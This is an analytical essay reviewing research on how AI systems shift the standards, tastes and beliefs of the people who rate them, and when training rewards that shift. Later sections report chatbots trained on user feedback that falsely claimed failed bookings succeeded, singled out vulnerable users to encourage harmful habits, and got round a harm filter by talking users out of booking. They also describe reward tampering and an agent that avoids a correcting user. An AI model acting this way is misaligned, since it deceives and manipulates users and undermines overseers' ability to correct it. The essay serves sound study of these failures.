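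Suppose a poetry critic reads one system's poems for a year, and comes to find the rhymes she used to enjoy trite and to prefer stranger work. Her taste may have improved, or it may have adapted to the system's habits. Poetry has no answer key that could show which happened, but other evidence can help. If her taste has improved, she should notice more differences between poems by people the system never imitated, and be able to point out features that other careful readers can then find. If she has merely adapted, her scores should have changed mainly for poems that resemble the system's. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a real improvement in taste might also begin with one kind of poem.

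Some apparent changes in a rater are only random variation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose answers to moral questions shifted over time. They may have been working out what they thought as they answered, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. If the shifts were random, a developer should use training methods that are robust to noise. The critic's first hundred scores are therefore a poor baseline unless she gives roughly the same scores when asked again the next day.

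The third case is a user who comes to expect less. His chatbot often misunderstands long questions. After some months he stops minding and gives four stars to answers he would once have given three. Nobody argued him into this, and he believes nothing false about the answers. He has changed, because he would now give an old answer a higher score even though it is no better than before.

When a rater's expectations drop, the harm to training depends on how the developer collects the scores. If the rater adds one star to everything, comparisons between two answers come out as before, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. A count of thumbs-ups would go up, though, and the developer might take that for progress. Comparisons are distorted when the rater's expectations drop selectively. If the rater forgives misunderstandings but still minds slow replies,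 he will start to prefer a fast answer that misses the point.

Developers also change raters on purpose, through written guidelines and annotator training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to get people to compare clips of a robot's behavior in the way a learning method assumes they do. The method might assume, for example, that people compare the reward earned within each clip, or how far each clip falls short of the best possible choices. If the assumption is wrong, the method draws wrong conclusions from the ratings. Developers can fix this by finding a better assumption or, as in this paper, by influencing the raters to fit the existing one. Raters influenced in this way would score the same clip differently, so they have changed by the definition used here, even though what they want from the robot can stay the same. Changing raters therefore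 doesn't always corrupt them, and few people would object to this kind of influence, provided the raters know about it.

### When is a change legitimate?

A developer who promises to give people whatever they ask for still has to decide what counts as changing a rater. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that the standard of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want. The developer can't aim for no change at all, either. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* holds that it is wrong both to cause illegitimate changes in people's values and to prevent legitimate ones. Values also change without AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational turnover and sudden changes in people's circumstances as causes,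 so a rater whose values stayed fixed would slowly stop representing anybody.

Perhaps a change is legitimate if the person endorsed it beforehand. This criterion protects natural Bob, and it permits changes people seek out, such as learning a language or quitting cigarettes. But people can't always judge in advance what they would come to value. A student who finds proofs pointless would not endorse becoming someone who loves them. Prior endorsement can also bind people who later change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If only her earlier wishes count, the assistant must keep refusing, even though she is an adult who has reconsidered.

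Asking whether the person endorses the change afterwards avoids that problem. Carroll and colleagues trace this test to Paul and Sunstein, who hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgment after it. The student who now loves proofs passes the test, but so does converted Bob. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an influence that changes people's preferences can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it.

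Later regret has a similar weakness as a warning sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for identifying distorted values in real conversations with chatbots. The user must link the shift or the regret to something the AI said or did, such as by saying they were "talked into" a moral position. Crediting a therapist for the change doesn't count, and neither does regretting an action without saying that the AI influenced the value behind it. These rules are sensible for avoiding false alarms, but they can detect only distortions that wore off or that the user noticed, because someone who was completely won over has no regret to report.

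Pettigrew suggests requiring endorsement both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues say their unanimous-improvement rule generalizes this requirement to long series of actions. The usual complaint is that the rule forbids too much, since it would stop the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

The rule can also permit too much, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The rule allows this because every version of Charlie prefers two units to one. But anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5, down from −1 before the system intervened. The rule doesn't count the harm of becoming anxious, because each version of Charlie compares the two futures at his own level of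 anxiety and the harm cancels out. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess, but it looks like a fairly clear case of achieving a good end by bad means.

That suggests judging the means directly, and counting a change as legitimate if good reasons produced it and the person could see and weigh them. This test separates Bob from Diana better than any score can, at least if the feed works by misleading him and the trainer doesn't mislead her. It also allows the mathematician's new trick and rules out the compliments. But many acceptable changes don't come from reasons. People come to like olives or free jazz mainly through exposure, and nobody has wronged them. A system can also steer someone using only true statements, by choosing which ones to mention.

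An account based on reasons is probably still the best of these answers for raters. A rater's job is to respond to what is good or bad about an output, and a change that doesn't come from such reasons has no particular tendency to improve the scores. But this account is also the most demanding for raters, because they need to be able to follow a proof to tell whether it gave them a good reason to change their standards, and if they can't, they may feel just as enlightened by a bad proof as by a good one.

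## How far raters' standards, tastes and beliefs move

Few researchers have asked the same person to score the same output twice. Most of the evidence on how AI changes people comes instead from repeated ratings of an unchanged system, stated preferences, or political opinions. A rater's standards, tastes and beliefs can all shift, by different amounts and in different directions, and some of these shifts would lower an AI system's score.

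### Criteria that form during grading

Raters partly work out their criteria by grading, though developers often ask them to apply fixed ones. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), when nine practitioners who use language models at work tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders. While the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, a model writes candidate checks for each criterion, as short programs or as grading instructions for another model. EvalGen then keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks.

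The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier marks. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so a different batch might have led the same person to different criteria.

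These raters changed their criteria within a single session. They probably did so by learning, since the outputs contained problems they had not thought of. The study was qualitative and didn't measure whether scores rose or fell. Scores would probably fall, because each new criterion gives an output one more way to fail.

Criteria drift can also spoil a grader built from early marks. EvalGen treats an output with a thumbs-up as passing every criterion. Suppose a user approves ten answers, three of which contain apologies, and only then decides that answers shouldn't apologize. Unless the user goes back and marks those three down, EvalGen will count them as evidence against a check that correctly flags apologies.

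Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found the same drift in interviews about nutrition and math teaching. Experts and ordinary users wrote criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and again after reading a model's output. Experts often had fact-based criteria after reading the prompt, and added more when they saw errors in the output. Ordinary users added criteria when they noticed something missing. After reading the output, both groups also converged on criteria about features it contained, as did five language models given the same job. This could favor the system under review if raters come to define a good answer by what its answers usually include. The interviews did not test whether scores rose as a result.

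### One idea, rated twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested for drift over weeks by having people rate the same item twice. The participants were 63 active researchers from six departments at Duke University. In two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, each participant gave seven research ideas an overall score from 0 to 10 and also scored them on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a recent paper close to the participant's field and was the same in both rounds. Participants did not know that an idea would repeat.

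Between rounds, the team used the first set of scores to tune the automatic evaluator that picked each participant's six AI ideas from a pool of 100. If the tuning worked and the scientists' standards stayed the same, the second six ideas should have scored higher than the first. They scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44 points. The team then subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas, to remove the shift in the rater. The corrected change was −0.16 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

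Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift. The average rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant (P = 0.12, interval −0.12 to 1.01), so standards may not have moved at all. The interval for the corrected gain also includes improvements larger than the original 0.29, so the tuning may well have worked. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which left less room for improvement. Without those ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, again too small to distinguish from zero.

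Individual scores were very noisy. The reported figures imply that changes in a person's score for the unchanged idea had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The team estimates that a person's score has to move by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before we can be confident that their view has really changed. The correction relies on only one repeated idea per participant, so the number it subtracts is unreliable.

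The study also doesn't show that AI caused the drift, if there was any, because every participant saw AI ideas and there was no unexposed group. Participants may have become more familiar with the rating form, or read something between rounds that changed their minds. The team checked several possible causes, including the order of the ideas, the quality of those just before the repeated one, the time between rounds and the participant's seniority, and none explained the changes.

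Participants scored the human-written ideas well above the AI ones, so the published idea may also have looked better because it followed a round of weaker AI ideas. In that case, the rise in its score wouldn't measure how leniently participants were judging AI ideas, and subtracting that rise could hide a real improvement.

Raters' priorities seem to have changed less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much each quality, such as originality or clarity, counted toward the overall score, though 63 people are too few to rule out modest changes. A general rise in leniency would distort average ratings more than comparisons between outputs.

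Raters' errors could also grow through a feedback loop, in which people's judgments train a system whose outputs then affect people's judgments. Zhang and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) as evidence that AI material can alter human standards and beliefs. A system could learn a slight error that raters share and repeat it until it looks normal to them. They would then be less likely to mark it down, and the system's score would rise.

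### Warmth that wears off

Researchers can track people's tastes over time by keeping a system fixed and asking for a rating after every conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot came in five versions that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experience and confided in the user. The team set this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activations at a chosen strength. This made the behaviour harder for users to change through conversation than if it had been set only by written instructions.

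After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warmth of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people growing to like the more formal, relationship-avoiding versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. Users rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful, and that comparison did not change significantly over the month.

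Users therefore rate a warm system lower as they get used to it. A developer who trains on ratings of first conversations will value warmth more than the same users would a month later. Developers could also easily make a system too warm, since users liked moderately relationship-seeking versions most and were put off by the most extreme one.

By some measures, participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as it appealed to them less. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. At the end, 44 percent chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship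 than users of the relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate group that had talked to the chatbot only once, the version made no significant difference to that interest a month later.

The team classified 23 percent of participants as liking the chatbot less over time but wanting it more. These people would lower the chatbot's score if the developer asked how much they enjoyed a conversation, but would probably raise it if the developer counted how often they came back.

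The participants acted as raters and gave more than 37,000 ratings of engagingness alone. But they rated a new conversation each time, so the study can't show how a participant would have rescored an old one. The study also ended when the chatbot use did, so it's unclear whether the boredom or the attachment lasted.

### More exposure, higher ratings

Other ratings rise with use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a study from Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and another had a profile based on a questionnaire. Users' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot, and of how competent and useful they found it, rose for every version, by 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations per session.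 Personalization made no difference to these ratings, though the researchers had expected that it might bring users closer to the chatbot.

Ratings rose for the version without any personal information, although it had no more data about its users on the fifth day than on the first. Dropouts can't explain the rise either, since the analysis covers only people who completed all five sessions. The raters may have changed, but the topic also differed each day, and the outputs may have improved because users learned how to get better answers. Ratings of the answers' appropriateness stayed flat, which suggests that people had not become more generous about everything. The study did not follow them after the fifth day.

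Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar rise with a chatbot whose memory they reset after every conversation. In their three-week study, 1,364 people in the United States either discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users of the agreeing and neutral versions felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, and the increase was steeper with the agreeing one. Since the chatbot could not remember earlier conversations, either the users had changed or they had learned to explain themselves better. Other ratings, such as how people felt after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

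People also rated how inclined they were to ask close friends and family for advice, and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with the agreeing version than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks. Users of the agreeing version were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects are small, at around 0.2 standard deviations. If they reflect a higher standard for what counts as being understood, that standard favored the chatbot.

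The feeling of being understood rose in this study but fell in the one by Kirk and colleagues. The studies used different models, countries and questions, so it's hard to know which result is more typical. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than simulated friendship. Users of the agreeing version continued to rate their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did. In Kirk and colleagues' study, warmth gave no advantage in helpfulness, and its advantage in engagement shrank.

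### Who people turn to next time

A rater may also come to prefer AI as a source before seeing any particular output. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The main analysis covers 944 people from two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

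Most of this difference seems to come from people who talked to a supportive stranger and became more willing to do it again, rather than from people moving toward AI. Based on the numbers in each group, about 62 percent of those assigned to a person had initially wanted an AI, and that share fell to 45.5 percent afterward. Among those assigned to the AI, the share was about 68 percent at first and hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the first question was about the experience they had recalled and the second was about a future one.

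The same experiments show that a rater's preference can affect the score. People rated the AI conversation consistently above the human one only if they had asked for an AI. Yet an automated grader scored the AI's replies as about equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. If using AI makes people prefer it, and that preference makes them rate its replies more highly, use could raise a system's score even if its replies stay the same. The effect of preference on ratings is less certain than the effect of use on preference, because people who chose an AI may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their ratings.

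Shi and colleagues have better evidence of a move toward AI from a 28-day study with OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose AI, and separately whether they would choose a person, for talking about personal issues:

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
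|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The assignment was random, so the subject of the conversations probably caused the difference between the groups. People who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT hardly changed, so practice alone had little effect. In all three groups, most people still said they would choose a person.

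The size of the shift among ordinary users is harder to judge. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but excluded some, including those who skipped daily tasks or used the chatbot very little. People who disliked it were probably more likely to drop out. Participants reported what they would choose, but the researchers did not track whom they actually confided in or whether their preferences lasted beyond the month. Nobody in this study was scoring answers for training, but a greater preference for AI would probably raise its ratings if the pattern from the shorter experiments holds.

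### Beliefs changed in one conversation

Conversations with AI can also change what people believe. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points out of 100 relative to four weeks with a relationship-avoiding one. A single conversation had no such effect. It isn't clear whether this belief would raise or lower a rater's scores.

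Deliberate argument works much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated it again. The table gives the average effect of each group of human persuaders, compared with a chat about something neutral, and how much further the AI moved opinion than they did:

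| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Of the people who began by opposing the statement, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. The human debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

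Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and started almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This may matter for training because people already tend to prefer long answers. Long answers full of information could both get a higher score and do more to change the rater's views.

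However, these participants scored their agreement with a policy, not the chatbot's output, and a person can be persuaded by an argument and still give the chatbot a low rating. The main comparison also measured opinions right after the conversation, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If that holds for newer systems, one conversation could still affect a rater's work weeks later, but more weakly.

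In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief in the theory. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more, than people who heard the case against it.

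A developer who used those average ratings to choose between the two models would have picked the one that promoted conspiracy theories. The new belief may not have caused the higher rating, since a conspiracy theory may just be more fun to hear about than a rebuttal. Later corrections undid the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

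### Eight weeks of covert argument

A persuasive conversation in an experiment is unlike ordinary use, where people mostly ask about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a more realistic test with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

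Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

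Openness probably isn't why the open conversation worked better. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of an AI conversation reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. An AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterargument. A focused conversation gives someone many relevant facts at once. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may have few chances to supply any, which would explain most of the difference Velez and colleagues found.

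The eight-week experiment measured the political views of users who were not acting as raters. A 1-point change in those views would barely raise or lower a chatbot's ratings. The result is reassuring about users who talk about many different things, but less so about paid annotators. Someone who grades 200 answers to statistics questions meets the system's ideas about statistics in every one and can't change the subject. Annotators may also have weaker views about how to mark a statistics answer than about economic policy, and so be easier to persuade. But they have written instructions, and their job is to look for mistakes. A before-and-after test on annotators could show which of these factors matters more.

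## When training rewards changing the rater

Most of the chatbots in these studies did not learn from the people they changed. Kirk and colleagues, for example, kept each version of their chatbot fixed for four weeks, so users' growing attachment was a side effect that could not make the chatbot better at producing attachment. If the researchers had kept training it on users' ratings, replies that led people to rate later replies more generously might have been credited with those higher ratings. Training would then have made such replies more common.

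### Three conditions

Training rewards a change in the rater only under three conditions:

1. The system's outputs reach the same person again after the change.
2. Later scores count toward the earlier outputs that caused the change.
3. The system can bring the person into a state in which they give higher scores, and the gain is larger than the cost of getting them there.

Suppose a user rates a chatbot's ordinary answers 7 out of 10. If the chatbot first warns that the question is almost impossible, the user is annoyed and gives that answer a 6, but then expects less and gives each of the next four ordinary answers an 8. The five ratings add up to 38, compared with 35 without the warning, so training on the total would favor the warning. Training on each answer's own rating would not, because 6 is less than 7. Training on the total would not favor the warning either if a different person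 rated the next four answers, since the total would be 34.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes such incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the system's actions to its reward. In the example, the path runs from the warning through the user's expectations to the later ratings, and cutting it at any point removes the incentive. A path shows only that the influence might increase reward, since its effect on the ratings could be zero or negative.

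How many of the conditions hold depends on how the developer collects and uses the scores:

| | One-off annotation | Continual training on user feedback | Recommender systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same person score again? | Within a batch, seldom after that | Yes, often for months | Yes, often many times a day |
| Do later scores count toward earlier outputs? | No | Only if the developer adds up ratings over time or picks versions by long-run results | Yes, if the system maximizes total engagement |
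| Could a changed person give higher scores? | Probably | Probably | Probably |

In one-off annotation, each score counts only toward the response that received it. A response can score higher by persuading the annotator to approve it, but it gets no credit for making them more lenient toward the next item. The same is true of user feedback if a thumbs-up counts only toward the reply above it. If training instead rewards total approval over a conversation or a month, earlier replies also get credit for making the user more lenient toward later ones.

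Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come closest to meeting all three conditions. As Carroll and colleagues point out, they maximize total engagement, and each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earned more reward under this same objective. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the recommenders now in use have found harmful long-term strategies.

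### Tampering with the scorer or with its view

A system can interfere with its reward by altering the function that computes it, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering, or by feeding that function false information, which they call input tampering. Reward function tampering includes feedback tampering, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. When the scorer is human, feedback tampering is close to changing the rater, and input tampering is close to fooling them.

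Both appear in a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward program at first wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who will correct the program, or step on tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximizes reward makes both valuable and collects both. In the other version, the agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them before walking to the goal.

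One remedy for the first problem is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from more generous scores later. But an agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its behavior has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, a version of reward lock-in. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to protect or alter it. It doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

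This second result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That may be roughly true of a program on a server, but a person's judgment also affects the world through what that person does. Someone a chatbot has persuaded to adopt a political view also votes and talks to friends, so a system whose goals depend on the effects of those acts could still gain by changing the person. The remedy therefore only partly carries over to human raters.

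### How far ahead training looks

The second condition depends on the horizon, meaning how many steps' worth of scores count toward an action. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system can't learn to do it from episodes of five.
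- It gives influence more time to repay its cost, as in Bob's case, where pushing conspiracy content pays only from the third step on.
- It brings delayed costs into the total. Clickbait wins a click today, but disappointed users click less afterwards, and a system that counts only today's click will miss this.

They also prove a general result about the second effect, for a simple world without chance events where a person can change once and never change back. If the system can score more per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon. For example, a change that loses 50 points and then adds an extra tenth of a point per step makes up the loss after 500 steps.

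Shortening the horizon therefore removes slow manipulation but leaves any that is rewarded immediately. For example, the next thumbs-up is enough to reward flattery like that of the GPT-4o update.

Lengthening the planning horizon can help with such cases, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested this against clickbait. But they warn that the same change could reward a system for building addictive habits, which take longer to form. In one of their toy examples, influencing a person loses the system 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains it 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step. Influence is the better choice only if the system plans for 6 to 15 steps. In another, deliberately contrived example, the best choice switches every time the horizon grows by one step, however long it already is. A developer therefore can't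 pick a safe horizon without knowing which kinds of influence are available to the system and when each would increase its reward.

### Selection between versions

Training a system on immediate scores doesn't guarantee that it will favor only short-term results, because developers also choose between trained systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study systems that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs, such as the users a recommender will meet. They call an incentive hidden if pursuing it would improve a system's results but the learning method can't detect it. A method that uses only the current step's score hides the benefits of changing people, but a second selection process around that method, such as choosing between trained systems, can reveal them.

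In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Agents that learned only from the current round almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each one still learned only from the current round. Agents that happened to have cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the worst were replaced, so they were more likely to survive.

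They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article makes a reader more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. This happened only among recommenders that were already more than 60 percent accurate, so weaker systems seemed unable to exploit readers' reactions. The researchers wrote those reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows selection amplifying a change but not how strongly real readers react.

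The attempted fix was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner later deals with the audience it has shaped. This directly targets the first condition. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Chatbot companies also select between versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. In each cycle, Meta drew on recent conversations with users, and it compared new versions with a baseline in seven-day tests. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

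Meta was more cautious with individual users' reactions. The main reward came from trained annotators. The company also built models to predict users' behavior, but it used only the predictions of whether someone would reply within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, and only to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues call such signals noisy and say using them well in reinforcement learning is an open problem.

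A developer could follow this policy and still reward changes in users through the week-long tests. A version will do better over seven days if it changes people so that they are more eager to return, but also if it is more enjoyable to use. The reported gains don't show which of these happened, though a test on people who had never used the product would help.

### Repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

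Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when a developer trains it on its users' ratings over and over. They used simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

- *Therapy*: the user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and wants encouragement to continue.
- *Booking*: the user asks for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see.
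- *Advice*: the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes.
- *Politics*: the user asks a question that gives away their political views.

The chatbot was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, and the next round began with the updated chatbot.

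Harmful behavior appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was more like a temporary loan than theft. It claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of risky acts, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

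At first, every simulated user rewarded this behavior. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then added users who rated sound advice highly. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and vulnerable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

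The model learned to single out vulnerable users even without being told they were gullible. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and the only visible difference between the groups was a favorite color. The model learned to treat users who liked red as vulnerable and users who liked blue as not. In another version, the two groups looked identical at the start, so the model had to infer who was vulnerable from the conversation and made more mistakes. In this second version, 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users became harmful, as did 20 percent of conversations with other users.

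The researchers tried two safeguards and found that both could backfire. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The second safeguard, which often helped, was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

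### Who was fooled and who was changed

These behaviors raised ratings in different ways:

| Behavior | How it raised the rating |
|---|---|
| Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | It fooled the user, who couldn't see the error |
| Talking the user out of booking | It changed what the user wanted to do, so the failure no longer mattered |
| Playing down the risks of an act | It changed the user's situation: they went ahead, enjoyed it and rated later replies higher |
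| Encouraging a harmful habit | The user already wanted encouragement |
| Agreeing with any political view | The user already liked agreement |

The advice setting matches the three conditions most clearly. The same user rated two replies in a row, the sum of the ratings counted toward both replies, and a user who had just enjoyed a risky act gave higher ratings. But being in a good mood is different from having a new standard for judging advice. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because "tampering" suggested deeper and more lasting changes to people than their experiments involved.

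The booking result also points to a risk in filtering outputs for false statements. Such a filter will more easily catch an output that fools the user than one that changes the user's mind with a remark about the weather. If the filter blocks outputs that fool the user, changing the user's mind can become the best remaining way to earn a high rating.

Conversations in the main experiments lasted at most two turns, and each began with a new user, so the chatbot could not have been rewarded for slowly changing someone's standards. The researchers also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

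### How much simulated users can show

A language model playing a gullible patient may reward things no real patient would. Some of the setup is also artificial, because the booking tool always fails and the risky act always turns out well at first. Williams and colleagues concede this but reply that their argument requires only a few real users whose ratings reward harmful replies. They expect such users to exist because people like validation, rate before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does, and because a few may want to steer it toward harm. Testing this on real people in distress would be hard to justify ethically.

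The result for 2 percent of users makes this reply fairly strong. The question is now whether a recognizable minority rewards harmful answers, rather than what typical users reward, and the evidence that many people rate agreement highly makes such a minority plausible. The simulation still can't show how large that minority is, or whether real people's ratings are consistent enough for training to find the pattern. Real users also stop using a product, complain, or change their minds after a bad week.

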